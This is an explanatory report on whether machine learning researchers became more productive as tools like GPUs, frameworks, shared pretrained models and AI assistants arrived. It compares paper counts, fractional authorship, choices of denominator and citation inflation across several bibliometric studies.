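# Did output per machine learning researcher rise or fall as tools improved?

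## What counts as a researcher's output, and which tools changed?

Output per researcher is the amount of research a field produces in a given period, divided by the number of people who produce it. In machine learning, where programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, both numbers have grown quickly since about 2012. The AI Index (2021), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University, counted 5,478 AI papers on the preprint server arXiv in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020. Researchers also gained software that does much of the mathematics for them, free copies of one another's trained models, far faster chips and, from late 2022, AI assistants that draft text and code.

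A sixfold rise in papers could come from better tools or from more researchers. If a field grows from 100 researchers publishing 100 papers a year to 200 researchers publishing 200, its output has doubled, but each researcher still publishes an average of one paper a year. If tools had also made everyone twice as fast, with nothing else changing, the 200 researchers would have published 400 papers. Whether output per researcher rose or fell therefore depends on what counts as output and who counts as a researcher, and neither choice is obvious in machine learning.

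### Papers, citations and measured progress

Papers are the easiest output to count, but most have several authors, so the count needs a rule for sharing credit. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual ones. Whole counting credits every author with one full paper. Fractional counting gives each of n authors 1/n of a paper. First-author counting gives all the credit to the first author.

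The rule matters a lot. Imagine four researchers who each write one paper alone, and who the next year help each other a little and put all four names on all four papers. Under whole counting each person's output has jumped from one paper to four. Under fractional counting it is still one, which seems right, since there are still four people and four papers. Li and colleagues put this as a pair of identities:

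- total papers = number of publishing authors × average fractional output
- average fractional output = average whole-count output ÷ average number of authors per paper

It follows that everyone's publication list can get longer while fractional output falls. Teams only have to grow faster than the lists do.

Neither rule distinguishes a paper that nobody reads from one that changes how the field works. Citation-weighted output makes some allowance for quality by counting papers in proportion to the citations they receive. But citations take years to arrive, and papers in a growing field can gain citations just because more papers are being written.

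Measured progress counts improvement in the technology rather than papers. Researchers usually gauge it with a benchmark, a fixed test for scoring and comparing models. ImageNet is the best-known example in computer vision. Its annual competition, which began in 2010, gave entrants roughly 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories for training and held back 150,000 more for the test. Entrants customarily report "top-5 error", the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reported a top-5 error of 15.3% in the 2012 contest, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network, known as AlexNet, did much to start the boom in neural networks.

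Because the test stays fixed, its scores can be compared across years, unlike papers. But the room for improvement shrinks as models get better. AlexNet beat the runner-up by 10.9 percentage points, and once the best models make errors on only 5% of images, no later model can beat them by more than 5 points. The AI Index reported in 2021 that performance was starting to flatten on some of the largest vision benchmarks, and that language models were reaching human level on a test that researchers had built because an earlier one had become too easy. Flattening scores may mean that researchers are achieving less, or just that the test has little room left to show improvement.

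We can avoid the ceiling by fixing the score and measuring the computing needed to reach it. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that amount. If one method needs 100 units of computing to reach some accuracy and a later method needs 50, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Computing here means the amount of arithmetic, not hours or dollars. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two graphics chips. Chips twice as fast would have finished within three days, but they would have done the same arithmetic, so algorithmic efficiency would not have changed.

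That separation is useful because raw benchmark scores reflect both researchers' ideas and their hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested their results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and bigger datasets. Such an improvement would raise the score per researcher even if no researcher had a new idea.

The three outputs can move in opposite directions. A group that splits one result into three papers triples its paper count, probably lowers its citations per paper, and improves no benchmark results. A single paper with a much better training method adds only one to the count, but it probably raises citations per paper and improves benchmark results. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) count at least five ways of measuring research productivity and conclude that "they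 do not move together". They borrow Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's phrase "production-progress gap" to describe publications rising while measures of breakthroughs stay flat. Their evidence comes from science as a whole, so it gives a reason to keep the measures separate in machine learning but doesn't show that they diverge there.

### Who is the researcher?

Economists call the denominator "research effort", meaning the amount of research input, usually measured as a number of people. At least four groups of people could be counted.

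The easiest way to count researchers is to include every publishing author, since the names are on the papers. Li and colleagues count anyone with at least one paper in a given year as active. Someone who spends the year on a project that fails and publishes nothing is therefore left out of the denominator. Under whole counting, this means average output per active author can never fall below one. A student who appears once, as the sixth of eight authors, also counts as much in the denominator as a full-time researcher. A large number of such newcomers can lower the average even while every established researcher is publishing more.

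Counting only first authors comes closer to counting the people who do the hands-on work, because in machine learning the first author is usually the person who ran the project. But it gives no credit to the rest of the team, so it leaves out more people as teams grow.

Professors are easier to follow over decades, and their number does not rise every time a student tries research for a year. But a professor's output depends partly on the size of their group. If a professor with five students and five papers a year takes on five more students and then publishes ten papers a year, output per professor doubles while output per student stays the same.

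Company staff also count as researchers, and they matter most for measured progress. According to the AI Index, 65% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2019, up from 44.4% in 2010, while the share entering academia fell from 42.1% to 23.7%. A count of professors therefore misses a growing part of the effort. Counting only company staff would miss university researchers, who still produced the largest share of peer-reviewed AI papers in every major region, while company-affiliated work made up only 19.2% of the American total. Company researchers can also improve a model without publishing, in which case they belong in the denominator when output is measured by benchmark progress but not when it is measured by papers.

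None of these is the correct denominator, but mixing them causes errors, such as dividing progress made largely inside companies by a count of academic authors.

### The tools, in order of arrival

Since about 2012, researchers have gained computing power, through more and faster chips, and tooling, meaning software frameworks, shared code and models, and AI assistants. The two help researchers in different ways, and graphics chips came first.

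**Graphics chips (from about 2009).** Graphics processing units (GPUs) were designed to draw images, but they do many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks. In *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina and colleagues used them to train a model with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in around a day. An ordinary processor had needed several weeks, and the time saved was mostly time spent waiting.

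But researchers also took on the new work of programming the chips. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote their own GPU code for AlexNet and then made it public. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) reports that research groups generally had to write and tune such low-level routines themselves, then do it again for each new generation of chips. The library it describes, from the chipmaker Nvidia, supplied the routines ready-made, so a researcher could train a standard image network without writing any parallel code.

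**Automatic differentiation (in wide use during the 2010s).** Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, and each adjustment requires a derivative for every parameter. According to *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015), researchers with a new model used to put considerable effort into working out the derivatives by hand and then coding them, which was slow and error-prone. A computer can instead estimate derivatives by changing one parameter at a time and re-running the model, but for AlexNet's 60 million parameters, each adjustment would take about 60 million runs.

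Automatic differentiation avoids both problems. The program breaks a calculation into elementary steps whose derivatives are built in, then combines them with the chain rule of calculus. For example, at x = 2 and y = 5, the derivative of ln(x) + xy − sin(y) with respect to x is 1/2 from the first term, 5 from the second and 0 from the third, which adds up to 5.5. Applying the chain rule backwards from a model's error gives the derivatives for every parameter in one pass, using a small fixed multiple of the computation needed to run the model. Neural network researchers had relied on a special case of this, backpropagation, since the 1980s. The general version let them try unusual new designs without working out the derivatives by hand.

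**Frameworks (2008 to 2019).** A framework combines code for computing derivatives, code for running models on chips, and a set of standard parts in one package. Theano, an early framework from the Université de Montréal, began development in 2008, according to *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016). Users wrote a model as a formula in Python, and Theano worked out the derivatives and compiled everything for an ordinary processor or a GPU, depending on one setting, so users didn't have to write a separate GPU version. However, compiling could take anywhere from seconds to several minutes, and error messages might point to code far from the actual mistake (Raschka, Patterson and Nolet, 2020, *Machine Learning in Python*).

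Caffe, released by Berkeley in 2014, addressed a different problem, the time it took to replicate published results. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) observed in *Caffe* that this could take a researcher or engineer months. Caffe let people describe a network in a short configuration file and start from a reference model that came with the recipe for training it. But Raschka and colleagues point out that anything outside the standard parts was hard to build.

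Google released TensorFlow in November 2015. Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) explain in *TensorFlow* that they designed it to run on anything from a phone to hundreds of machines because maintaining separate systems for large-scale training and small devices had been a burden. TensorFlow became so popular that Theano's development stopped in 2017.

PyTorch appeared in January 2017, led by researchers at Facebook. It executes each line of a program immediately, so there is no long compilation to sit through, and a researcher can inspect intermediate results with ordinary debugging tools. An older framework, Torch, already allowed this in 2011, but in a language called Lua, and many researchers wanted Python. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, spell out the bargain they had in mind: losing 10% of speed for a much simpler tool is acceptable, losing 100% is not. This is an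 open trade of computing power for researchers' time. It evidently appealed to people, since TensorFlow 2.0 adopted the same style in 2019, according to the short history in *BurTorch* (2025). (Accounts differ by a year or more on some of these dates. *BurTorch* lists Theano under 2010 and PyTorch under 2016.)

**Shared pretrained models (widespread from about 2019).** Sharing began on a small scale with Caffe's reference models. The company Hugging Face made it routine in language research with the library described in *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019). Users could download a trained model with two lines of code and then adapt it to a new task, which is called fine-tuning. By mid-2020, users had contributed 2,097 models. Hundreds of groups could now build on one group's expensive training run instead of repeating it or rebuilding the model from its description in a paper.

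**AI assistants (from late 2022).** Generative models were released to the public in November 2022. Among the tasks these models help with, Castellacci and colleagues list drafting manuscripts, writing and debugging code, summarising literature and looking for weaknesses in a paper before submission. Earlier tools had mostly shortened the time from an idea to an experimental result. Assistants also shorten the time from a result to a paper, so they could raise paper counts even if the experiments didn't change.

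Much of this history comes from the people who built the tools. They are good sources on which chores went away, but measuring how many hours researchers saved requires controlled comparisons.

### Two rival answers

Hardly anyone disputes that these tools removed work. The disagreement is over what became of the time.

On one view, researchers used the gain from better tools to run more experiments and get more results, so output per researcher rose. On the other view, rising difficulty cancelled the gain. Rising difficulty means that each unit of effort yields less progress as a technology advances and researchers use up the easier improvements. A researcher with PyTorch and a modern GPU would then achieve about as much as a researcher in 2012 did without them, and would achieve far less today without those tools.

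The second view has precedent in economics, where a well-known line of work holds that ideas are getting harder to find. One proposed reason is that people have to learn more before they can add to a growing body of knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues also record objections. Some critics think ideas are becoming easier to produce, some think the measurements are flawed, and some think new technologies have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. Those alternatives have also drawn criticism.

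The dispute is hard to settle from output alone because harder problems can offset better tools. Suppose a researcher in 2012 could run 10 experiments a month, and one in 10 led to an improvement, giving one improvement a month. Better tools then raise the pace to 20 experiments a month. If one in 10 still works, output doubles. If only one in 20 works, output stays at one improvement a month, just as it would if the tools had been useless and the problems had not become harder. If one in 30 works, output falls by a third, even though the tools doubled the researcher's pace. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the tools, or about the difficulty of the problems, that does not come from the output figures.

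The two views can also both be right, about different outputs. Writing a paper may have become easier while moving a benchmark became harder.

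## Do machine learning researchers write more papers each than they used to?

Machine learning researchers put their names on more papers a year than they did in the early 2010s, but the field produces slightly fewer papers per author. The two measures moved in opposite directions because the average AI paper now has almost twice as many authors. Li and colleagues made the fullest count, which covers computer science papers up to 2025 across arXiv preprints, submissions to one large machine learning conference, and DBLP, a bibliography of formally published work.

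### Longer lists, larger teams

For all computer science preprints on arXiv, dividing the papers each author appears on by the authors per paper gives these averages for fractional output:

- 2010–2012: 1.54 papers ÷ 2.64 authors = 0.58
- 2023–2025: 2.36 papers ÷ 4.75 authors = 0.50

The average author was listed on 53% more papers a year, but the average team grew by 80%, so fractional output fell by about 15%. Every 100 authors produced 58 papers a year between them in the early period and 50 in the late period.

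The number of papers grew because the number of authors grew. The growth rates in the study imply that, between the two periods, the number of authors multiplied by about 14.3 and output per author by about 0.85, so the number of papers multiplied by about 12.2 (14.3 × 0.85). Li and colleagues take logarithms, which turn this product into a sum, and attribute 106% of the growth in papers to the number of authors and −6% to output per author. The first share is above 100% because the number of authors grew faster than the number of papers.

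AI follows the same pattern at a faster pace. Li and colleagues group eight arXiv categories as "Broad AI", including machine learning, computer vision, language and robotics. These categories accounted for about 70% of the growth in computer science papers. By the study's growth rates, the number of AI papers grew roughly 42-fold and the number of AI authors roughly 46-fold. The average AI author appeared on almost 70% more papers per year, a larger increase than in computer science as a whole, but team size grew by 87%.

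The study covers the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three best-known machine learning conferences. Between 2017 and 2025, submissions grew 23.9-fold and the number of people submitting grew 25.0-fold. These counts include rejected papers, so changes in how many papers were accepted can't have affected them.

The table sets these results beside those for the other populations in the study.

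| Papers counted | Years compared | Papers each author appears on | Authors per paper | Fractional output per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI preprints | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | +69.5% | +87.2% | −9.5% |
| All computer science preprints | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | +53.1% | +80.0% | −14.9% |
| Mathematics preprints | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | +3.7% | +25.4% | −17.3% |
| Physics preprints | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | +17.7% | +55.4% | −24.3% |
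| ICLR submissions | 2017 to 2025 | +37.3% | +43.7% | −4.5% |
| Computer science papers in DBLP | 2010 to 2023 | +9.9% | +34.8% | −18.5% |

Fractional output fell in every row, but less in AI than in mathematics or physics. This may be weak evidence that the new tools helped, since AI researchers gained the most from machine learning software. It is weak because the fields differ in much besides their software. Physicists also took up arXiv long before most AI researchers did, so preprint counts may not be comparable across the fields.

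In the AI categories, growth in the number of first authors accounts for 97.4% of the growth in papers, so papers per first author may have risen by about 10% over 13 years. This is consistent with the fall in fractional output, which divides the same papers among all authors, because the number of people who were never first author grew fastest.

Papers per first author also contributed more to the growth in computer science papers in the latest years. They accounted for 8.9% of that growth between 2022 and 2025, while fractional output accounted for 1.1%. AI assistants spread during those years and may be part of the reason, but we can't tell from paper counts alone.

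Teams had been growing long before this. In the almost half a million AI conference and journal papers that Zhou, Pan and Ke collected for *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), the average number of authors rose from 2.1 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2021, and the share of papers with a single author fell from 31% to 3%. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the average number of authors per paper at NeurIPS, another of the three leading machine learning conferences, roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. Larger teams may mean that a paper takes more work than it used to, in which case a constant number of papers per author would represent more research.

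### A steady average, but different people

Average fractional output in arXiv computer science fell by only 1% between 2021 and 2025, even though individual researchers' publishing rates changed. Li and colleagues sorted authors by whether they had published in each of the two years, and their figures are enough to rebuild both averages. The last column of the table below is the number of authors multiplied by their average output.

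| Year and group | Authors | Fractional output each | Papers (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: still active in 2025 | 68,081 | 0.699 | 47,600 |
| 2021: not active in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | 29,900 |
| **2021: everyone** | **155,620** | **0.498** | **77,500** |
| 2025: also active in 2021 | 68,081 | 0.988 | 67,300 |
| 2025: new since 2021 | 203,928 | 0.328 | 66,900 |
| 2025: returning after a gap | 36,574 | 0.493 | 18,000 |
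| **2025: everyone** | **308,583** | **0.493** | **152,200** |

The 68,081 people who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%, from 0.699 papers each to 0.988. But their share of all authors fell from 44% to 22%. Two-thirds of the 2025 authors were new, and on average they produced about a third as much as continuing authors. This influx almost exactly offset the gain, so average output per author barely changed.

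The 41% increase probably overstates how much research itself changed. The comparison follows the same people over four years, and a second-year PhD student in 2021 may have been supervising students by 2025. Researchers tend to publish more as they move into senior roles, with or without better tools. Separating the effect of experience from that of the period would require the same comparison for an earlier period, such as 2011 to 2015.

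One comparison does hold career stage roughly fixed, and it goes the other way. Li and colleagues measured the share of authors credited with less than a quarter of a paper for the year. Among people in their first year on arXiv, that share rose from 47% in 2021 to 57% in 2025. It rose from 30% to 39% among those one to three years in, and from 20% to 27% among those with four or more years behind them. Nine in ten of these low-output authors in 2025 had a single paper with at least five names on it. So at every stage, more people were appearing once, as part of a large team. However, this comparison covers only the least productive authors, and output among the most productive was rising at the same time.

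About three-quarters of the "new" entrants to arXiv computer science between 2010 and 2024 had already published somewhere else. Of the 2024 entrants who came from outside computer science, about 40% had published in life sciences or medicine and 35% in engineering. If a biologist writes four papers a year and posts one of them, on reading scans with a neural network, under a computer science category, the count includes the biologist as one full author but only one of the four papers. The 0.328 therefore measures only what entrants added to computer science on arXiv, and many of them produced more than that in total.

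### The gap between similar researchers

If tools had sped everyone up by a similar amount, researchers who once published at the same rate should still publish at about the same rate as each other. Li and colleagues tested this by ranking authors by their total output for 2018–2020, dividing the ranking into twenty equal groups, and following each group to 2025.

About nine-tenths of the increase in variance between 2021 and 2025 came from differences among people in the same group. The researchers also measured inequality among people who published in both years, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone produces the same amount and approaches 1 when one person produces everything. The coefficient rose in all twenty groups.

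Gains were uneven among the top 5% of continuing authors, ranked by first-author papers in 2018–2020. By 2025, their average number of first-author papers had risen by about a third and the 90th percentile by two-thirds, but the median was still two a year. That median can miss a modest rise because first-author papers come in whole numbers. The pattern is similar for fractional counts, which don't have this problem. In the top 5% by fractional count, the average rose by about a third and the median by less than a tenth, with 56% of people increasing their output and 43% reducing it.

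In 2025, 2,512 people, or 0.8% of authors, had more than four fractional papers each. An author whose papers all have five names on them would need more than 20 papers in a year to reach that level. This group's share of all computer science papers on arXiv rose from about 7% in 2021 to 11% in 2025, but the group accounted for only about a sixth of the field's increase in papers.

In *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, Azad and Banu (2024) examined 87,137 papers from 11 AI conferences and found that researchers with dozens of papers at a single conference in a single year were becoming more common. ICLR has now capped submissions at 20 per author. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than that the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers wrote that they found it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to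 20 papers, but they set the limit that high partly because junior researchers in large groups don't always control which papers their group's leader expects to be named on. A very long publication list can therefore reflect how many people a researcher supervises.

### Why output per professor doubled

Supervision also explains the best-known claim that AI researchers are publishing far more. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that output in AI doubled within a decade to over 4.5 papers per person a year, while output in other areas of computer science was fairly stable. They project that the AI figure will pass six by 2030. Bingsheng He co-wrote both this paper and the study that found fractional output slightly falling.

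The two results differ because they have different denominators. Chen and colleagues call theirs a "per-author" rate in their abstract, but their formula divides papers at the leading AI conferences by the number of professors. The list of professors comes from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their conference papers. According to its *Faculty Submission* page, CSRankings accepts only full-time, tenure-track staff who can supervise computer science PhD students on their own. A professor who works in several areas counts as a fraction in each.

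PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and company staff therefore add papers to the top of the fraction and nobody to the bottom. A third identity makes the effect visible:

- papers per professor = papers per author × authors per professor

At ICLR, the number of papers per author barely changed between 2017 and 2025. If it was similarly steady at the other conferences, papers per professor could double only if authors per professor roughly doubled too. At half a paper per author, 4.5 papers per professor would mean nine authors per professor. That figure is only illustrative because it mixes conference and arXiv data, but it is a plausible size for a research group plus a share of the authors working in industry.

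Chen and colleagues took their method from *ICLR Points* (Luo 2025), which used it to compare fields. Luo divided the number of professors in each field by the number of papers at its leading conferences, and found that a programming languages paper takes about five times as much professor time as a machine learning paper. But Luo warned that the result depends on how many students and grants the professors have, and on what the conferences require. Comparisons over time depend on these factors too. Luo counted every paper at the listed conferences, including any with no professor among its authors. If Chen and colleagues did the same, an increase in papers from company laboratories could by itself raise output "per professor".

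The direct evidence that professors were gaining students comes from an earlier period and covers all of computer science. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) compared 104 North American departments in 2003 and 2014. The number of tenure-track professors rose from 2,714 to 3,176, while the number of PhDs awarded annually rose from 670 to 1,404, increasing annual PhDs per professor from 0.25 to 0.44.

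The amount of work passing through a professor's group did double, but that is weak evidence that each person in the group got more done.

### Before deep learning, and in other sciences

Blackburn and colleagues counted papers and authors at conferences and workshops sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery from 1990 to 2012, before most of the new tools arrived. Papers rose from 2,650 a year to 14,521, and authors rose from 4,865 to 35,725. Papers per author therefore fell by about a quarter, from 0.54 to 0.41.

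That is about 1.3% a year. The later fall on arXiv, across all of computer science, is about 1.2% a year. The two collections of papers are different, so the rates may be similar by chance. Still, if frameworks and shared models had transformed the number of papers a researcher can write, we would expect a clearer change in the rate around 2012.

Larger teams also explain much of the earlier fall in fractional output. The average author appeared on 1.2 papers a year in 1990 and 1.4 in 2012, but authors per paper rose from 2.1 to 3.4. The median author's fractional output fell from 0.5, equivalent to one paper with one co-author, to 0.33, equivalent to one paper with two.

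Newcomers can't explain all of the fall in fractional output. Blackburn and colleagues repeated the count for established authors, whose papers spanned at least five years, which removes most students who publish once and leave. These authors averaged 1.7 papers a year, up from 1.4, but their median fractional output fell from 0.5 to 0.33, just as it did for everyone else. Even the top 1% of all authors fell from 2 fractional papers a year to 1.8.

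Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, assembled the publication records of 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. They sorted departments into five bands of prestige and found that in every band, annual papers per professor had risen by 0.72 to 1.23 each decade for more than 40 years. Over four decades, that adds about three to five papers a year per professor.

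But Way and colleagues gave every coauthor full credit for each paper, so larger research groups could account for the rise. The study also covers only people who still held posts in 2011–12, so its figures for the 1970s rest on professors who started young and stayed, and omit those who retired or left. Blackburn and colleagues had argued that professors with more students ought to be publishing more, but weren't. Their evidence that professors weren't publishing more was the output of authors in general, and Way and colleagues' direct count of professors is more convincing on that point.

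Inequality among these professors fell, with the Gini coefficient dropping from 0.62 in the 1970s to 0.40 in the 2000s. If professors are any guide to the wider field, the widening gaps since 2021 reverse an earlier trend.

Other sciences look much like computer science. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, compared the first ten years of publishing for researchers who started in 1996–1999 and those who started in 2011–2014. In five fields of science, engineering and health, the later group's publication lists were 22% to 46% longer, and their papers had 39% to 62% more authors. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the later group's output ranged from 8% higher in chemistry and materials science to 9% lower in the life sciences. Of these two changes, only the fall in the life sciences remained under other reasonable ways of doing the calculation. In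 engineering, publication lists grew by 44% and the number of authors per paper by 47%, and the change in credited output was too small to distinguish from zero.

Leibel also describes a 2016 study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of researchers who started publishing between 1900 and 1998. It found no increase in fractional output over the century. Researchers gained typewriters, photocopiers, computers and email during that time. If fractional output did not rise with any of those, it is less surprising that it did not rise with machine learning frameworks, and this may reflect how researchers share credit more than how good the tools were.

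### Where the counts could be wrong

Researchers have no universal identifier, so a count of authors depends on matching names. This counts one person who publishes under two spellings as two authors, which makes output per author too low. It can also count two people with the same name as one author, which makes output per author too high.

Some researchers are counted more than once because their names appear in different forms, but this is too rare to explain the 15% fall in papers per author on arXiv. To account for the fall, double counting would have to inflate the later author count by roughly 15% relative to the earlier one. When Li and colleagues cleaned and matched the names for 2025, the author count fell by 1.4%.

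Shared names are harder to rule out. Leibel restricted the study to Western institutions partly because many names become nearly identical when written in the Latin alphabet. Some of the most prolific authors in the data may be several people with the same name. If shared names have become more common in AI, there are more authors than counted, and fractional output has fallen further than measured. Shared names could also exaggerate the gains of continuing authors, because a name that belongs to several people is more likely to appear in both 2021 and 2025, and the output credited to it grows whenever another person with that name joins the field.

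An arXiv count includes only the papers people choose to post. A researcher who wrote three papers a year throughout, but posted one in 2011 and all three in 2024, would seem to have tripled their output. Researchers did start posting more of their work, to some extent. From 2010 to 2023, computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold, while formal publications in DBLP only doubled. The share of DBLP authors with a linked preprint rose by 25 percentage points.

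DBLP is therefore a useful check. The average author's paper count there grew by only 9.9%, which suggests that a good part of the 53% rise on arXiv came from researchers posting more of their papers rather than writing more. Fractional output fell by 18.5%, slightly more than on arXiv. If anything, the change in posting habits seems to have made researchers' output look higher than it was. However, DBLP covers all of computer science, so the true figure for AI could differ.

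Way and colleagues compared DBLP with professors' own CVs and found that it covered about 55% of the professors' publications in the 1980s and over 85% by 2011. A professor who wrote a steady four papers a year would have appeared to go from 2.2 to 3.4. They corrected for this, so it doesn't explain the growth they found. In later studies, improving coverage would also tend to raise apparent output per author, so it is unlikely to explain a fall.

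**Equal shares.** Fractional counting takes no account of who did most of the work. Leibel instead used a formula that gives larger shares to people nearer the front of the author list. In its basic form, the author in position i on a paper with n authors receives

(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

On a five-author paper, the first author gets a share of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ÷ 5, or about 0.46, and the last gets 0.04. The last author of a scientific paper is often the head of the research group, so Leibel changed the formula to give last authors the second-largest share.

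*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) points out that any rule for dividing credit gives the same average over all authors if the shares for each paper add up to one, because the total is always the number of papers. The averages of 0.58 and 0.50 would therefore not change under Leibel's formula. The comparison between groups could change, though. Equal shares understate new entrants' contribution if they are often first authors, and overstate it if they are usually in the middle of the list.

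Cunningham and colleagues found that fractional output across 23 fields fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020. It fell faster afterwards, but they think missing recent records exaggerate the later drop. They suspect that "gift" authorship, which credits people who contributed little, explains part of the decline. If one of four authors did nothing, they argue, the other three each receive 0.25 of a paper when they deserve 0.33.

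That is unfair to the three, but it doesn't necessarily lower the average number of papers per author. A professor who adds their name to ten of their students' papers is already counted as an author, so adding it to an eleventh doesn't increase the number of authors. Gift authorship lowers the average only when it adds someone who would otherwise have published nothing that year. The growing number of authors with one paper and at least four co-authors could be such people, but they could also be students who are learning, engineers who built the software or doctors who labelled the scans. The author list doesn't show which of them contributed enough to be on it.

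## Is the average paper worth as much as before?

Papers per author have fallen slightly in AI since the early 2010s, but researchers could still be producing more if the average paper were worth more than it used to be. Citations show how much other researchers use a paper, and re-tests show whether its reported improvement holds up when someone else repeats the comparison. Neither clearly shows whether the average paper has become more valuable. Citations per paper rise for reasons unrelated to quality, and the usual correction for this also removes any change in average quality. Some widely reported improvements have disappeared in re-tests under fair conditions, but nobody seems to have checked whether this happens more often now than in 2012.

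### Why citations per paper rise

Every citation a paper receives is an entry in another paper's reference list. In a field that cites only its own work, it follows that:

- average citations per paper = average length of a reference list × (number of citing papers ÷ number of cited papers)

Citations per paper can rise even if the cited papers are no different. A field might publish 100 papers one year and 100 the next. If each new paper has 10 references, all to the previous year's work, the older papers receive an average of 10 citations each. If the field instead publishes 200 papers in the second year, the same older papers average 20 citations, and if each new paper also has 30 references, they average 60.

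Growth at a steady rate raises the average number of citations per paper once, and then the average stays level. If this field doubled every year and each paper still had 10 references, papers from every year would average 20 citations. The average keeps rising only if growth speeds up, reference lists get longer, or other fields start citing the work.

In machine learning, growth did speed up and lists did get longer. Publication at 13 leading AI conferences accelerated after 2015, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, found. The average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and about 61 in 2022, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*. The longer lists alone would multiply the average paper's citations by more than five. (The lists then shrank a little, to about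 55 entries in 2024, and nobody has established why.)

The two causes may be connected. *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (2023) links longer reference lists to the growing number of articles published, at least since researchers began searching for papers electronically.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, describe the same process across all of science. Total citations grow by about 5% a year, doubling roughly every 14 years. In the 1980s the median paper received 2 citations within five years of publication, and by the 2000s it received 9. If citations measured worth directly, the typical paper would have become more than four times as valuable in about two decades, which is hard to believe.

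Very recent papers have the opposite problem, because they have had little time to collect citations. In the conference data of Li, Jin and colleagues, citations peak in 2020 and then decline, and they offer this lack of time as one explanation. A fair comparison has to count each paper's citations over the same number of years after publication.

### The usual correction fixes the average at one

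The standard remedy is to divide each paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. A paper with 20 citations when the average is 10 scores 2, and so does a paper with 120 citations when the average is 60. *The Memory of Science* (2016) applies a correction for citation inflation to research careers that began at different times. The correction makes sense there because a researcher who started in 1985 shouldn't look worse than one who started in 2015 just because reference lists used to be shorter.

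But dividing by the average can't show whether the average paper has improved, because the average score is always one. The table below shows an invented field in two different years.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 6 | 12 |
| Papers | 3 | 6 |
| Citations to each paper | 2, 4, 12 | 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 80 |
| Average citations per paper | 6 | 30 |
| Raw citations per author | 3 | 15 |
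| Corrected scores | 0.33, 0.67, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 1.33, 2.67 |
| Total of corrected scores | 3 | 6 |
| Corrected score per author | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Papers per author | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Output per author has grown fivefold in raw citations but hasn't changed in corrected citations. The last two rows of the table are therefore identical, and they would be identical however good or bad the later papers were.

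The same applies to the real figures. If we divided each arXiv AI paper's citations by the average for AI papers that year and counted papers fractionally, citation-weighted output per author would fall by 9.5%, just as fractional output did, regardless of any change in the papers' quality.

Economists can correct wages for inflation because they can price the same basket of goods in two different years. Citations have no equivalent basket, so correcting them for inflation relies on how many the average paper receives, which is what we wanted to learn about.

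Comparing AI papers' citations with the average for all of science would avoid fixing AI's own average at one. But if AI grew faster than other fields, or its reference lists lengthened faster, its papers would rise against the scientific average without getting any better.

There seems to be no published trend in citation-weighted output per machine learning author, though the data to calculate one exist. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assembled a yearly record, from 1993 to 2021, of publications, citations and a combined measure of the two for 223,703 people who wrote 115,235 machine learning papers. A trend based on these data would have to use either raw citations, which are pushed up by citation inflation, or corrected citations, which would show the same trend as the paper count.

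### Top papers and concentration

Counting highly cited papers per author is more promising, but the result depends on how "highly cited" is defined. The number of papers in the top 1% by citations grows in proportion to the total, so counting them shows the same trend as counting all papers. A fixed threshold, such as 1,000 citations, gets easier to reach as reference lists lengthen.

A bar set at some multiple of the average avoids both problems. In the invented field above, one paper in each year has at least twice the average number of citations. The later year has twice as many authors, so the number of such papers per author has halved, even though the corrected score per author is unchanged. This would mean that a smaller share of authors were writing papers that stood out, but it wouldn't show whether the other papers had become better or worse.

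A small share of AI papers receives a large share of the citations. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 60,406 papers from seven leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The average ICLR paper had 230 citations, but the median paper had 35. At NAACL, a language conference, the average was 163 and the median 26. Average citation counts therefore reflect a small number of famous papers much more than the work of a typical researcher.

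It is less clear that citations are becoming more concentrated. The Gini coefficient for citations stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 at most of these conferences. Citations were spread most evenly around 2019 to 2021 and became more concentrated afterwards, but concentration did not rise steadily over the decade.

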